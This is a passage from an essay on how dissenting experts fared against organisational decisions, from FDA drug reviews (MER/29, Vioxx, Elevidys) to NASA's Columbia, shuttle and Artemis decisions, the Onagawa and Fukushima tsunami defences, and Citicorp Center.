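| Dogs, February 1960 | One developed eye opacities and went blind | Nothing about the eyes of that dog |
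| Rats in a long study, February 1960 | 25 of 36 developed eye opacities | Nothing |

The FDA had the same power over MER/29 as over thalidomide, and at first it used that power. It told Merrell that the application was incomplete and the margin of safety looked low, and it asked for longer studies in rats and dogs. Murray, who would later deal with Kelsey, replied that the animals had shown no blood changes. The FDA approved the drug in April 1960.

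More than 100,000 people took MER/29 in 1960 alone, according to *Roginsky v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc.* (1967), a Second Circuit appeals decision in another patient's lawsuit. In January 1961 a rival company, Merck, told Merrell that the drug had given Merck's test animals cataracts. Merrell decided to repeat the experiment and did not tell the FDA. By October its own dogs had cataracts, and so did patients at the Mayo Clinic. Merrell proposed a warning letter to doctors, and the FDA made the company strengthen it. Merrell withdrew the drug on 17 April 1962.

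Braithwaite estimates that 300,000 Americans used the drug, while TIME's *Medicine* reported almost half a million at the time. Hundreds of users sued, and some courts judged Merrell more harshly than others. The Second Circuit upheld compensation for one plaintiff but found too little evidence in that case for punitive damages.

Refusing to alter the chart would probably not have saved these patients. Jordan's superiors could have asked someone else to do it, and the application contained plenty of other false data. Telling the FDA might have worked, as it did decades later when a former executive reported falsified data at the drug maker Ranbaxy. Jordan had no authority to refuse approval. The FDA's reviewers did, but they did not know about the fraud because everything they learned about the animal tests came through Merrell.

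Kelsey might have done no better with the MER/29 application. Her most useful evidence against thalidomide came from a medical journal, which Merrell could not edit.

### Vioxx: a safety office that could only advise

By 2004 the FDA had an Office of Drug Safety, which studied drugs already on sale. It could not restrict or withdraw them itself and had to persuade the Office of New Drugs, which had usually approved them, to do so.

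David Graham, the safety office's associate director for science and medicine, told a Senate committee what this meant for Merck's arthritis drug Vioxx (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). In November 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial found five times as many heart attacks among patients on high-dose Vioxx as among those on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. About 18 months later, the FDA added information on heart attacks to the Vioxx label, but not in the warnings section. Graham said the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

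Graham spent nearly three years on his own study, using records from the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. It covered 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, a rival drug, Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden death 3.7 times at high doses and 1.5 times at low doses. In August 2004 Graham planned to tell a conference that doctors should stop prescribing the high dose. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to keep him from presenting the paper. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing the conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning.

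On 22 September a senior manager in Graham's office called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later. That November, California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* cited a *Washington Post* report that FDA managers had anonymously phoned a whistleblower-protection group to discredit Graham.

Graham mainly objected to the burden of proof. Before approval, a company has to show with about 95% confidence that its drug works. After approval, he said, the FDA expected safety reviewers to show harm with the same confidence. He compared this standard to a 95% chance of rain, which was inaccurate because a statistical test does not give the probability that a drug is dangerous. But he was right that the standard makes common harms hard to establish.

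Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack in a given year anyway, and a drug raises that to 1.5%. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, researchers would expect 10 heart attacks without the drug and 15 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need roughly 7,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Yet if a million people took the drug, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

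The officials had reasons to be cautious. Graham had not assigned patients to Vioxx or Celebrex at random, so those who took Vioxx may have been less healthy to begin with. Pain relief also matters to people with arthritis. *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (Kweder, 2004), the FDA's statement to the committee, began by stressing the "unmistakable and significant health benefits" of modern drugs. But a preference for randomised trials does not explain why officials were so calm, since VIGOR was a randomised trial. Merck's explanation about naproxen was possible, but the FDA let the company keep selling the high dose without requiring it to prove that explanation first.

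Graham had warned about the harm Vioxx caused. He estimated that the drug had led to between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases of heart attack and sudden cardiac death in the United States, and that 30–40% of those affected had probably died.

Only a small part of that toll came after managers resisted the conclusion of Graham's study. If the cases were spread evenly over the five years he described, between 340 and 530 occurred each week. Roughly 2,700 to 4,300 would then have occurred in the eight weeks or so between his main results and the withdrawal, and he had recommended stopping only the high dose. Most of the harm came earlier, while he was still gathering evidence. If his office had been able to suspend the high dose after VIGOR, Merck would have had to gather the evidence instead.

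Graham's advice had often worked before. He testified that, by his own count, he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs over his career and only two were still on the market. The record does not show how much his advice contributed to each withdrawal. Withdrawals could also be slow. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure, stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000, more than two years after it was withdrawn in Britain.

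### Elevidys: reviewers whose director disagreed

Kelsey signed her own letters to Merrell. She noted in her oral history that the FDA had since moved that task up to a division director. The decision on Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta Therapeutics, was made above that level.

Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys. Their muscles waste away because they lack a protein called dystrophin, and most become unable to walk and die young. The therapy makes the body produce a miniature version of the protein. In 2023 Sarepta sought accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to rely on an indirect sign of benefit, in this case production of the miniature protein, while the company gathers better evidence.

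Three FDA review teams recommended rejecting Elevidys, according to Citeline's *Sarepta's Elevidys*. Sarepta's case relied on results in four- and five-year-olds, but the reviewers thought this subgroup could not support the conclusion. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled them and approved Elevidys for that age group. In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks explained his decision and wrote that he had read the staff's reviews and recommendations. BioPharma Dive reported that he disagreed with how they had interpreted the results.

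A larger randomised trial then missed its main goal of improving boys' scores on a measure of movement. The reviewers objected again in 2024, writing that the data did "not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness" in patients of any age who could still walk, MedCity News reported. The randomised trials had not included patients who could no longer walk. Marks nevertheless extended approval to both groups from the age of four. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, criticised both approvals in February 2025 and called for the FDA to change how it settles such disputes.

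Marks had a serious argument for approving Elevidys. Boys who received it in the trial did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could get up from the floor. Muscle lost while waiting for another trial does not grow back, so if the drug worked, a refusal would have harmed patients permanently. The reviewers could answer that secondary measures often look good by chance, especially when a trial has several.

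In March and June 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta at first refused but agreed a few days later. Before the end of the month, it resumed shipments for patients who could walk. In November the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver failure. It also withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk, leaving Elevidys approved only for those aged four and over who could.

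The reviewers' published objections in 2023 and 2024 were mainly about whether Elevidys worked, and the deaths did not prove them right on that point. But if the FDA had followed their advice in 2024, it would have prevented both deaths, unless the patients had received the drug in a trial. As with thalidomide, refusing approval could have protected patients from a harm that was not the main reason for refusing. Patients may reasonably accept a small risk of liver failure from a drug that keeps them walking, but that risk is much harder to justify without good evidence that the drug works.

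The July dispute also shows why the timing of a refusal matters. Sarepta needed the FDA's consent to sell the drug, but once the drug was approved, the FDA had to ask the company to stop. Kelsey had made the same point about the 1960s, when withdrawing an approval was so tedious that reviewers preferred to settle every problem before approval.

### What it costs to refuse a good drug

Thalidomide made Kelsey famous, and she received a presidential award in August 1962. Congress passed a stricter drug law that year, requiring evidence that drugs were effective as well as safe. The official who left for Merrell thought her award had taught the FDA a bad lesson because it "created a great incentive to do nothing".

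He was defending his later employer, but the incentive is real. When a reviewer approves a dangerous drug, its victims can be found and may testify before Congress. Patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that earlier approval would have saved them. If reviewers delayed ten drugs by a year, and one would have killed 500 people in that time while each of the others would have saved 100, the delay would prevent 500 deaths and allow 900. People would probably remember the reviewers for the 500 deaths they prevented.

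Even thalidomide had a possible benefit. The usual sleeping pills were barbiturates, which people could use to kill themselves. In April 1961 Merrell began arguing that thalidomide was much harder to overdose on. Kelsey acknowledged some truth in this but did not think it outweighed the uncertainty about the drug.

The former official described a case that was, by his account, more clearly a bad refusal. Merrell had made an antibiotic from an ingredient that was past its supplier's expiry date. Merrell's tests showed that the ingredient and the product still met every standard, and no law forbade using it. The FDA refused to certify the batches for months, and by the time it released them, the product had lost its market.

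A veto is therefore easiest to defend when waiting does little harm and going ahead could do permanent harm. This was broadly true of a new sleeping pill and of a shuttle launch that could wait for warmer weather. Delay was much more harmful in the case of Elevidys, because untreated patients were losing muscle every month.

The rules Kelsey worked under also limited the damage a stubborn reviewer could do. She had 60 days to respond and had to list specific deficiencies. She recalled that it "really was not sporting" to set an application aside and then declare it incomplete at the last moment. Merrell could have answered her main question by studying thalidomide throughout pregnancy, and if the drug had been harmless, the study would have helped the company's case.

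## Formal routes for dissent: NASA after the loss of Columbia

In January 2003, foam struck a wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA's engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers cancelled the request, and Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The engineers had no rule like the one that let Kelsey hold up thalidomide at the FDA, which made the company answer her. After the accident, NASA gave its staff a formal way to record a disagreement and take it as far as the head of the agency.

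Because NASA changed its rules, one can compare how the same organisation handled dissent before and after. But the accident probably also made managers more cautious, which is hard to separate from the effect of the rules.

### The requests for photographs

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam made a hole in the wing's leading edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got in and melted the wing's structure.

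Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Bob Page, who led the group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for photographs of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. On 21 January a contractor's manager asked another NASA manager, Lambert Austin, about similar help on behalf of worried employees. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, e-mailed the team's request to his own superiors, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

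Austin and Hale each contacted the military about getting photographs. Linda Ham, who chaired the group of managers running the mission, stopped these efforts on the morning of 22 January. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, NASA made and withdrew its request within 90 minutes. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for photographs, and all said no, but she never asked Rocha's team. In The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003), Ham said she had spent the day trying to find out who wanted the photographs and could not.

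Ham also worried that turning Columbia towards the cameras would interrupt its science experiments, and she thought nothing could be done about any damage. Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough to help, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be.

Rocha's team took the cancellation as a final rejection of its own request, although Ham had mainly been reacting to the requests Hale and Austin had started. A contractor's manager had said that NASA would seek photographs only if there was a "mandatory need", and most of the team didn't know what that meant. The engineers had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the photographs they wanted in order to assess it.

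On 22 January Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He quoted the NASA safety posters that said, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the photographs through her own department. Rocha declined, thinking managers would not change their minds without definitive data.

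### Why the engineers fell silent

Some members of the team told investigators that they feared ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed their concerns. But they had also partly reassured themselves with their own damage estimate. They used Crater, a computer model calibrated on small pieces of debris, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the full thickness of a heat-resistant tile, but the engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer.

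At a briefing on 24 January, the team reported that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain this was. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. An hour later a manager summarised the results for Ham's group. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but nobody asked a technical question. The last remaining case was damage near the landing-gear door. By 26 January Rocha had accepted an analysis that found no danger there either. He and his colleagues still wanted the photographs, but they were no longer telling anyone that Columbia was unsafe.

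The managers' own expert, Calvin Schomburg, told them to expect only some tile repairs after landing. Schomburg knew about tiles but was not an expert on the carbon panels of the leading edge, where the foam had hit. Ham had read the earlier argument for flying despite foam losses and told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this showed that her attention had shifted to the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if the argument was wrong.

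The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had required engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, rather than requiring proof that it was safe, as they had before the Challenger launch. Safety staff attended the meetings but did not challenge anyone. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, heard about a possible request for photographs of Columbia in orbit and left the decision to the shuttle's managers.

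### Whether photographs could have saved the crew

Several NASA officials told investigators that they could not have saved the crew even if they had known about the hole. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) describes how NASA tested that claim by designing a repair and a rescue.

For the repair, astronauts would have stuffed the hole with scraps of metal and held them in place with a bag of water, which would freeze. NASA rated this "high risk". The rescue looked better, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called it "challenging but feasible". By working around the clock, NASA could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready to launch by 10 February. Columbia's crew had enough canisters for removing carbon dioxide from the air to last until 15 February.

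The rescue plan assumed that nothing would go wrong and that NASA would accept any risk to Atlantis, which might have lost foam from its own tank. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia rescue mission feasible, but unlikely* (2003) gave it virtually no chance of happening, partly because the plan required conclusive proof of the hole. In CBS News' *Shuttle Rescue Try Was Possible*, Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, said he had no idea whether it would have succeeded.

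Judging by the dates, NASA made a serious mistake in delaying the request for photographs as well as in cancelling it. A rescue could work only if managers were certain of the damage before 22 January. Rocha sent his request on the afternoon of 21 January, so even immediate approval might have come too late. Page had asked on 17 January, early enough for photographs and then a spacewalk to inspect the wing, but Hale did not call the military until five days later. A prompt response to Page would have given the crew some chance of survival, though a much smaller one than Challenger's crew would have had if NASA had waited for warmer weather.

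### What NASA changed

NASA had already tried to make its safety staff independent after Challenger by creating a safety office at headquarters, but staff at its centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

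The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, an engineering chain of command separate from the programme's managers. It would control the technical requirements, and any exception to them would need its approval. One model was the US Navy's submarine reactor programme. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), NASA first gave this authority to individual engineers but later spread it through its ordinary engineering and safety departments. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and its governance policy (NASA, 2023) requires that they be appointed and funded separately from the programmes.

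A technical authority's direction about its own requirements binds the programme, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, but a manager who disagrees can appeal to a higher level. This puts the burden of appealing on whoever wants an exception. This rule would not necessarily have helped Rocha, because NASA had no requirement to photograph a damaged shuttle.

For disagreements like his, NASA introduced the dissenting opinion, which it renamed Formal Dissent in 2020. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* gives staff three choices after a decision: agree, disagree but support it, or dissent. Hyde and colleagues describe a similar procedure for dissenters today:

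1. The dissenter tells a technical authority, who must help the dissenter through the process and see that someone documents it.
2. Both sides agree on what the dispute is about. Each then sets out its view of the risks and the specific points on which they differ.
3. A manager at the next level decides, and the dissenter gets an answer.
4. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal through successive levels, up to NASA's Administrator.

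NASA forbids retaliation against anyone who uses the process. If the process had existed in 2003, Rocha would have had an approved way to go over his superiors' heads, which he had been reluctant to do. A joint written account of the dispute would probably also have shown that Ham did not know Rocha's team wanted the photographs.

But the process might still have discouraged Rocha. Hyde and colleagues call it "data-driven" and expect a dissenter to bring a well-supported argument, whereas Rocha was complaining that he lacked data. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* warns staff that a dissenting opinion "is a big deal". This warning may keep trivial disputes away from senior managers, but it could also put off an engineer who is afraid of looking foolish. To counter this, NASA expects technical authorities to seek out people who might disagree. Even so, Hyde and colleagues describe technical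 arguments that drag on after a programme has accepted a risk, because people still strongly disagree but nobody files a formal dissent.

The process also doesn't give engineers a final veto. The engineering, safety and programme chains all lead to the Administrator, who can overrule any of them.

As a simpler measure, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA make images of every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement and inspect the heat protection early in every mission. As with Chevron's later protocol for leaking pipes, nobody would then have to argue for precautions.

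### STS-121: the Administrator overrules his chief engineer

The new arrangements had a hard test in 2006, when foam was again a problem as NASA prepared the shuttle Discovery for flight STS-121. The fuel tank had 37 foam "ice frost ramps", each weighing about a pound and a half, and engineers had not found a way to stop them from shedding pieces.

Kestenbaum (2006) reported that, at the review before the flight, two of about 20 senior officials voted against launching. They were Chris Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, and O'Connor, who three years earlier had left the question of photographs to the shuttle's managers. Others agreed with them. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a joint propulsion group from three NASA centres, which warned that a "catastrophic outcome could easily happen in the life of the program".

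NASA Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation," he said in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*. If foam damaged Discovery on the way up, the crew could still reach the International Space Station and repair the shuttle or wait there for another. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this reasoning. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reported that both had added handwritten notes to the flight certificate saying they did not oppose Griffin's decision. Their joint statement, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006), still said that NASA should redesign the ramps before launching.

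Redesigning the ramps was not obviously safer. In a wind-tunnel test, a large chunk of a redesigned ramp blew off, while the old design shed only a little foam, according to Spaceflight Now. But Griffin was taking a serious risk with the shuttle, and he said he would move to shut down the programme if NASA lost another shuttle.

Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right. The propulsion group had warned about the risk over the life of the programme, and any single flight was likely to return safely even if the group was right.

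NASA clearly handled the 2006 objection better than the request from Rocha's team, which never learned exactly who had refused it or why. The 2006 dissenters signed their objection on the document that authorised the launch, and the head of the agency had to answer them in public. He also had a plan for getting the crew home if the dissenters were right.

### STS-119: waiting for proof

NASA's engineers had more success in 2009. On a flight in November 2008, one of the valves controlling the flow of hydrogen gas had moved without a command. Engineers later found that a piece had broken off the poppet, the part that moves up and down inside the valve. The piece covered about 87 degrees of the poppet's circumference, according to Zeitler, Sueme and colleagues (2010), in *MPS GH2 Flow Control Valve Poppet Failure Investigation Summary*. The fear was that a fragment could do serious damage during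 a launch.

Discovery's next flight, STS-119, was due on 19 February. NASA could not simply fit new valves, because only 12 certified ones existed and nobody had made any for years. NASA's case study (2013) describes a review on 3 February at which the engineering and safety organisations wanted significantly more work. NASA postponed the launch, treating the lack of proof as a reason not to fly, which it had not done before Challenger's launch. John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager, did not expect a problem but said, "we don't have the proof in hand", according to *Valve Concerns Delay February Space Shuttle Launch*.

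By the next review, on 20 February, the shuttle programme wanted to fly with the valves already installed. NASASpaceflight reported in *STS-119* (2009) that several people came to the meeting intending to record their dissent. Harwood (2009) reported in *Shuttle launch put on hold* that the managers still could not agree after 13 hours, so senior officials declined to set a launch date. Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, told SpaceNews that schedule pressure had not driven the decision.

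Discovery finally launched in mid-March, after engineers tested what damage loose fragments could do and found a better way to check the valves for cracks. The shuttle returned safely.

The objections clearly changed the decision, but it is much less clear that they prevented an accident. The earlier flight had survived a broken valve, and nobody knows whether the valves NASA wanted to use in February would have broken. Still, the delay lasted less than four weeks and gave NASA new evidence. Senior managers knew the engineers still disagreed and were unwilling to launch without their agreement, so the engineers did not have to appeal to the Administrator.

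### Starliner: a safe return and a critical inquiry

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule Boeing built for NASA. They planned to stay 8 to 14 days, but several thrusters failed on the way. After reviewing flight data and testing on the ground, NASA decided to bring the capsule home empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA*.

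California Insider reported that the capsule also lost thrusters it was using for re-entry. This supports NASA's caution more strongly than anything that happened after STS-121 or STS-119, since it shows that the problem had not gone away. NASA had good reason to fear the risk it avoided, but the capsule landed safely, so a crew on board would probably have survived, and the landing gives no sign that NASA prevented a disaster.

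The findings of NASA's own investigators cast doubt on how well its reforms had worked. In February 2026 the agency released their report and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as the losses of Challenger and Columbia. The investigators blamed "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" as well as the hardware, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Jared Isaacman, the Administrator, said the most troubling failure was "decision making and leadership", according to Michigan Public (2026).

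Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) also reported accounts of communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the Starliner mission. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), Roberto saw many of the same problems that he and two colleagues had found in their research on Columbia, where technical experts had struggled to express dissent and share bad news. By 2024 NASA had had a formal process for dissent for well over a decade, but it evidently did not ensure that people could disagree constructively in tense meetings.

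The investigators' criticism and the cautious decision are compatible. NASA had launched the crew despite problems on Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights. An objection that kept the astronauts on the ground until Boeing fixed the thrusters would have protected them during the docking as well as the return.

### Artemis II: objections from a former astronaut

In 2022 NASA sent its Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. The heat shield came back with cracks and missing pieces in more than 100 places, according to Fortune (2026). NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the shield because the material was not porous enough. For Artemis II, the first flight with astronauts, NASA kept the same type of shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to manage the heat (Jatan, *Moon Monday #257*). Replacing the shield might have delayed the flight by a year or more, according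 to The Space Review.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and an expert on heat shields, thought NASA did not understand the problem well enough to put people on board. He compared NASA's crack-prediction tool with Crater. According to Behind the Black, he argued that neither was based on the underlying physics.

On 8 January 2026 Isaacman invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to headquarters to question the engineers who had investigated the heat shield. The Silicon Graybeard (2026) reported that the meeting lasted more than three hours. But Isaacman said at the start that he had accepted the decision to fly. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda complained that NASA did not let him present his own case. NASA's engineers did present data, though, suggesting that the capsule's hull could survive re-entry even if the heat shield failed.

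Artemis II launched on 1 April and brought its four astronauts home safely on 10 April. Photographs of a white patch on the capsule led some people online to claim that the heat shield had failed. NASA replied that the patch matched its test results, according to Scripps News' *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* (2026).

The safe landing only weakly supports NASA's decision, because both sides expected the flight to succeed. Before the flight, another outside critic told Scientific American that it probably would, since he did not think the risk of failure was above 50%. The condition of the recovered shield is better evidence. If the new path caused much less cracking, as NASA's theory predicted, the engineers understood the problem better than Camarda thought.

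Camarda no longer worked for NASA, so his dissent was not internal and he had no formal right of appeal. He got a long, detailed answer after the decision because Isaacman chose to give him one.

### Recorded, answered or decisive

| Decision | Was the objection on record? | Who answered it? | Did it change the decision? | What the outcome shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of Columbia, 2003 | Partly; Rocha never sent his strongest e-mail | Nobody gave the team a direct answer | No | The danger was real; photographs might have made a rescue possible |
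| Launching STS-121, 2006 | Yes, on the flight certificate | The Administrator, in public | No | One safe flight, which was likely even if the dissenters were right |
| Launching STS-119, 2009 | Yes, at the flight reviews | Senior managers, with new tests | Yes, they delayed the launch | NASA reduced a risk; nobody knows whether the valves would have failed |
| Returning Starliner's crew, 2024 | Unclear | Managers reviewed new data and tests | Dissent's contribution is unclear | Thrusters failed again, but the capsule landed safely |
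| Flying Artemis II, 2026 | Yes, from outside NASA | The Administrator and his engineers | No | A safe landing, which even a critic thought probable |

NASA became much better at recording and answering objections, at least for the shuttle. It is harder to say whether objections became more decisive. Only the delay to STS-119 clearly resulted from dissent, but the later flight could not show that dissent had prevented a failure.

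The shuttle's accident record also doesn't show whether formal routes for dissent prevented failures. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions and none in the 22 after Columbia. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

A count of formal dissents, and of how many led managers to change a decision, would be more useful. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels across the US government by the watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which those channels had led to change. That may partly be because technical disputes that engineers settle quietly rarely make the news.

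NASA's process was also designed for technical decisions, but staff have since tried to use the idea more broadly. FLYING reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former employees signed a letter of "formal dissent", warning of dire consequences from rapid changes the White House was imposing on the agency. But they addressed the letter to NASA's interim administrator, who had no power to overrule the White House.

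## Engineers who prevailed: the Onagawa nuclear plant and the Citicorp tower

NASA's engineers delayed the STS-119 launch by less than four weeks. Two other engineers won much larger concessions. By one account, Yanosuke Hirai persuaded a Japanese power company to build a nuclear plant on much higher ground than others thought necessary. The plant survived a tsunami in 2011. William LeMessurier persuaded an American bank to reinforce a skyscraper it had just opened. No storm tested his advice, and later research suggests that the tower may not have needed the repairs.

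### The height of the Onagawa plant

Tohoku Electric planned its first nuclear plant, at Onagawa on Japan's Pacific coast, before engineers could simulate tsunamis on computers. Its staff searched old records, interviewed local people and estimated that a tsunami would reach about 3 metres there. The company nevertheless built the plant at a height of 14.8 metres.

Sato, in *Social Responsibilities of Engineers Engaged in Mega Technologies*, gives much of the credit to Hirai, a civil engineer and former vice president of the company who sat on the committee advising it about the site. Hirai cited the Jogan tsunami, which struck the coast in 869, and insisted on preparing for another that size. Many people disagreed, but the company's president sided with him. Hirai also warned that the sea would draw back during a tsunami and could leave the cooling pumps running dry.

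The earthquake of March 2011 lowered the site by about a metre, to 13.8 metres, and the tsunami then rose to about 13 metres. If the site had been a metre lower, the sea would have come over it. Some water still got in through a seawater channel and flooded part of the second reactor's cooling equipment, but a duplicate system kept working. The sea then fell below the plant's intakes for several minutes, but the channels behind them held enough water to run the pumps for about 40 minutes. All three reactors shut down safely.

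The evidence that high ground protected the plant is much stronger than the evidence about Hirai's role. Sato relied largely on Tatsuji Oshima, who had trained under Hirai. Oshima privately printed his recollections in July 2011, four months after the tsunami, when he already knew that Hirai's warning had come true. Sato also worked for the research institute where Hirai had been a director.

Two Tohoku Electric engineers, Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), give a different account in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*. They write that the company had compared several options and already favoured about 15 metres when it asked nine experts for advice. The experts warned that an earthquake like those of 869 or 1611 might produce a higher tsunami than more recent ones had, but concluded that about 15 metres was enough. Sasagawa and Hirata's account of this decision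 names the committee's chairman, Masashi Honma, but not Hirai.

Both accounts could be true. The experts did discuss the tsunami of 869, as Oshima recalled, and Hirai may have pressed for a high site before the company made its comparison or kept others from lowering it afterwards. But if the company would have chosen 15 metres anyway, Hirai defended a good decision without changing it. It is safer to credit a group of engineers and advisers who looked beyond the 3-metre estimate than to credit Hirai alone.

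### The wave that TEPCO calculated in 2008

Further down the coast, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. It put the first four reactors at 10 metres. The pumps that drew in seawater for emergency cooling stood at only 4 metres, according to Japan's science ministry (MEXT, 2026).

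The table draws mainly on the Science Council of Japan's *我が国の原子力発電所の津波対策* (2019), a report on how the country's nuclear plants had prepared for tsunamis. The table includes a third plant, Tokai Daini. Each operator measures heights from a local reference level, but the three levels differ by less than 20 centimetres.

| Plant | Height of the main site | First estimate of a tsunami | Highest estimate before 2011 | Tsunami in 2011 |
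|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 14.8 m | About 3 m | 13.6 m (2002) | About 13 m |
| Fukushima Daiichi, units 1–4 | 10 m | 3.1 m | 15.7 m (2008) | 14–15 m |
| Tokai Daini | 8.9 m, with seawater pumps at 4.2 m | 2.4 m | 6.6 m (2007) | Up to 6.2 m |

According to a 2002 government assessment, a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast. On that basis, TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami from such an earthquake off Fukushima would reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site and stand 2.6 metres deep around the fourth reactor building.

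TEPCO already had good reason to fear flooding at Fukushima Daiichi. In 1991 a leaking seawater pipe flooded one of the plant's emergency diesel generators. In 2006 TEPCO told regulators that a wave one metre above ground level would knock out the plant's power supply. The Science Council of Japan concluded that operators and regulators had foreseen what such a wave could do, but had mostly argued about whether one could occur.

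TEPCO asked Japan's civil engineering society to work out what kind of earthquake to assume off Fukushima, and did not build new defences. Kaido (2019), in *真実を隠すことはできない！正義を今、求めるこの手に*, says that senior managers had earlier approved a plan to act on the government's assessment, but shelved it on 31 July 2008 and used the request to buy time. Kaido represents victims of the accident, and Japanese courts later acquitted the former executives tried over it.

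Asking for further study was defensible, because no one had recorded such an earthquake off Fukushima and the government had not supplied a model of one. But TEPCO could have protected the plant in the meantime. In 2007 a Japanese nuclear safety agency had studied a flood at a French plant and found that watertight doors would be an effective precaution. That same year, a local government published a higher tsunami forecast for Tokai Daini, and the plant's operator raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 7 metres in response. The 2011 tsunami reached at most 6.2 metres there.

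It is harder to say whether a sea wall would have saved Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO calculated that the water would reach only 9.3 metres near the second reactor, so a wall built to that estimate might have been too low in places. Watertight rooms for the generators and switchgear would have helped wherever the water came from.

Onagawa had other advantages too. Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues* mentions its newer design, some luck, and one external power line that survived the earthquake when four others failed. Tohoku Electric's Matsunaga (2024) also credits earlier work to strengthen the plant against earthquakes. But the surviving power line probably doesn't explain why Onagawa fared better than Fukushima Daiichi. Fukushima Daiichi lost its external power in the earthquake, but its emergency generators started and failed only when the sea flooded them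 about 50 minutes later. The water also covered the plant's switchgear, so a working power line would have been little use.

### The students' questions about Citicorp Center

Citicorp's 59-storey headquarters in New York opened in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so LeMessurier, the structural engineer, supported the tower on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Giant diagonal braces carried the loads to these columns. The joints in the braces were designed to be welded, but the steel company proposed cheaper bolts and LeMessurier's New York office agreed.

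According to Morgenstern's *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (1995), LeMessurier took a call in June 1978 from a student whose professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. Lee DeCarolis, then a first-year architecture student, later identified himself as the caller. But he writes in *Citicorp Building* that he never told LeMessurier anything was wrong and knew nothing about the winds that came to worry the engineer.

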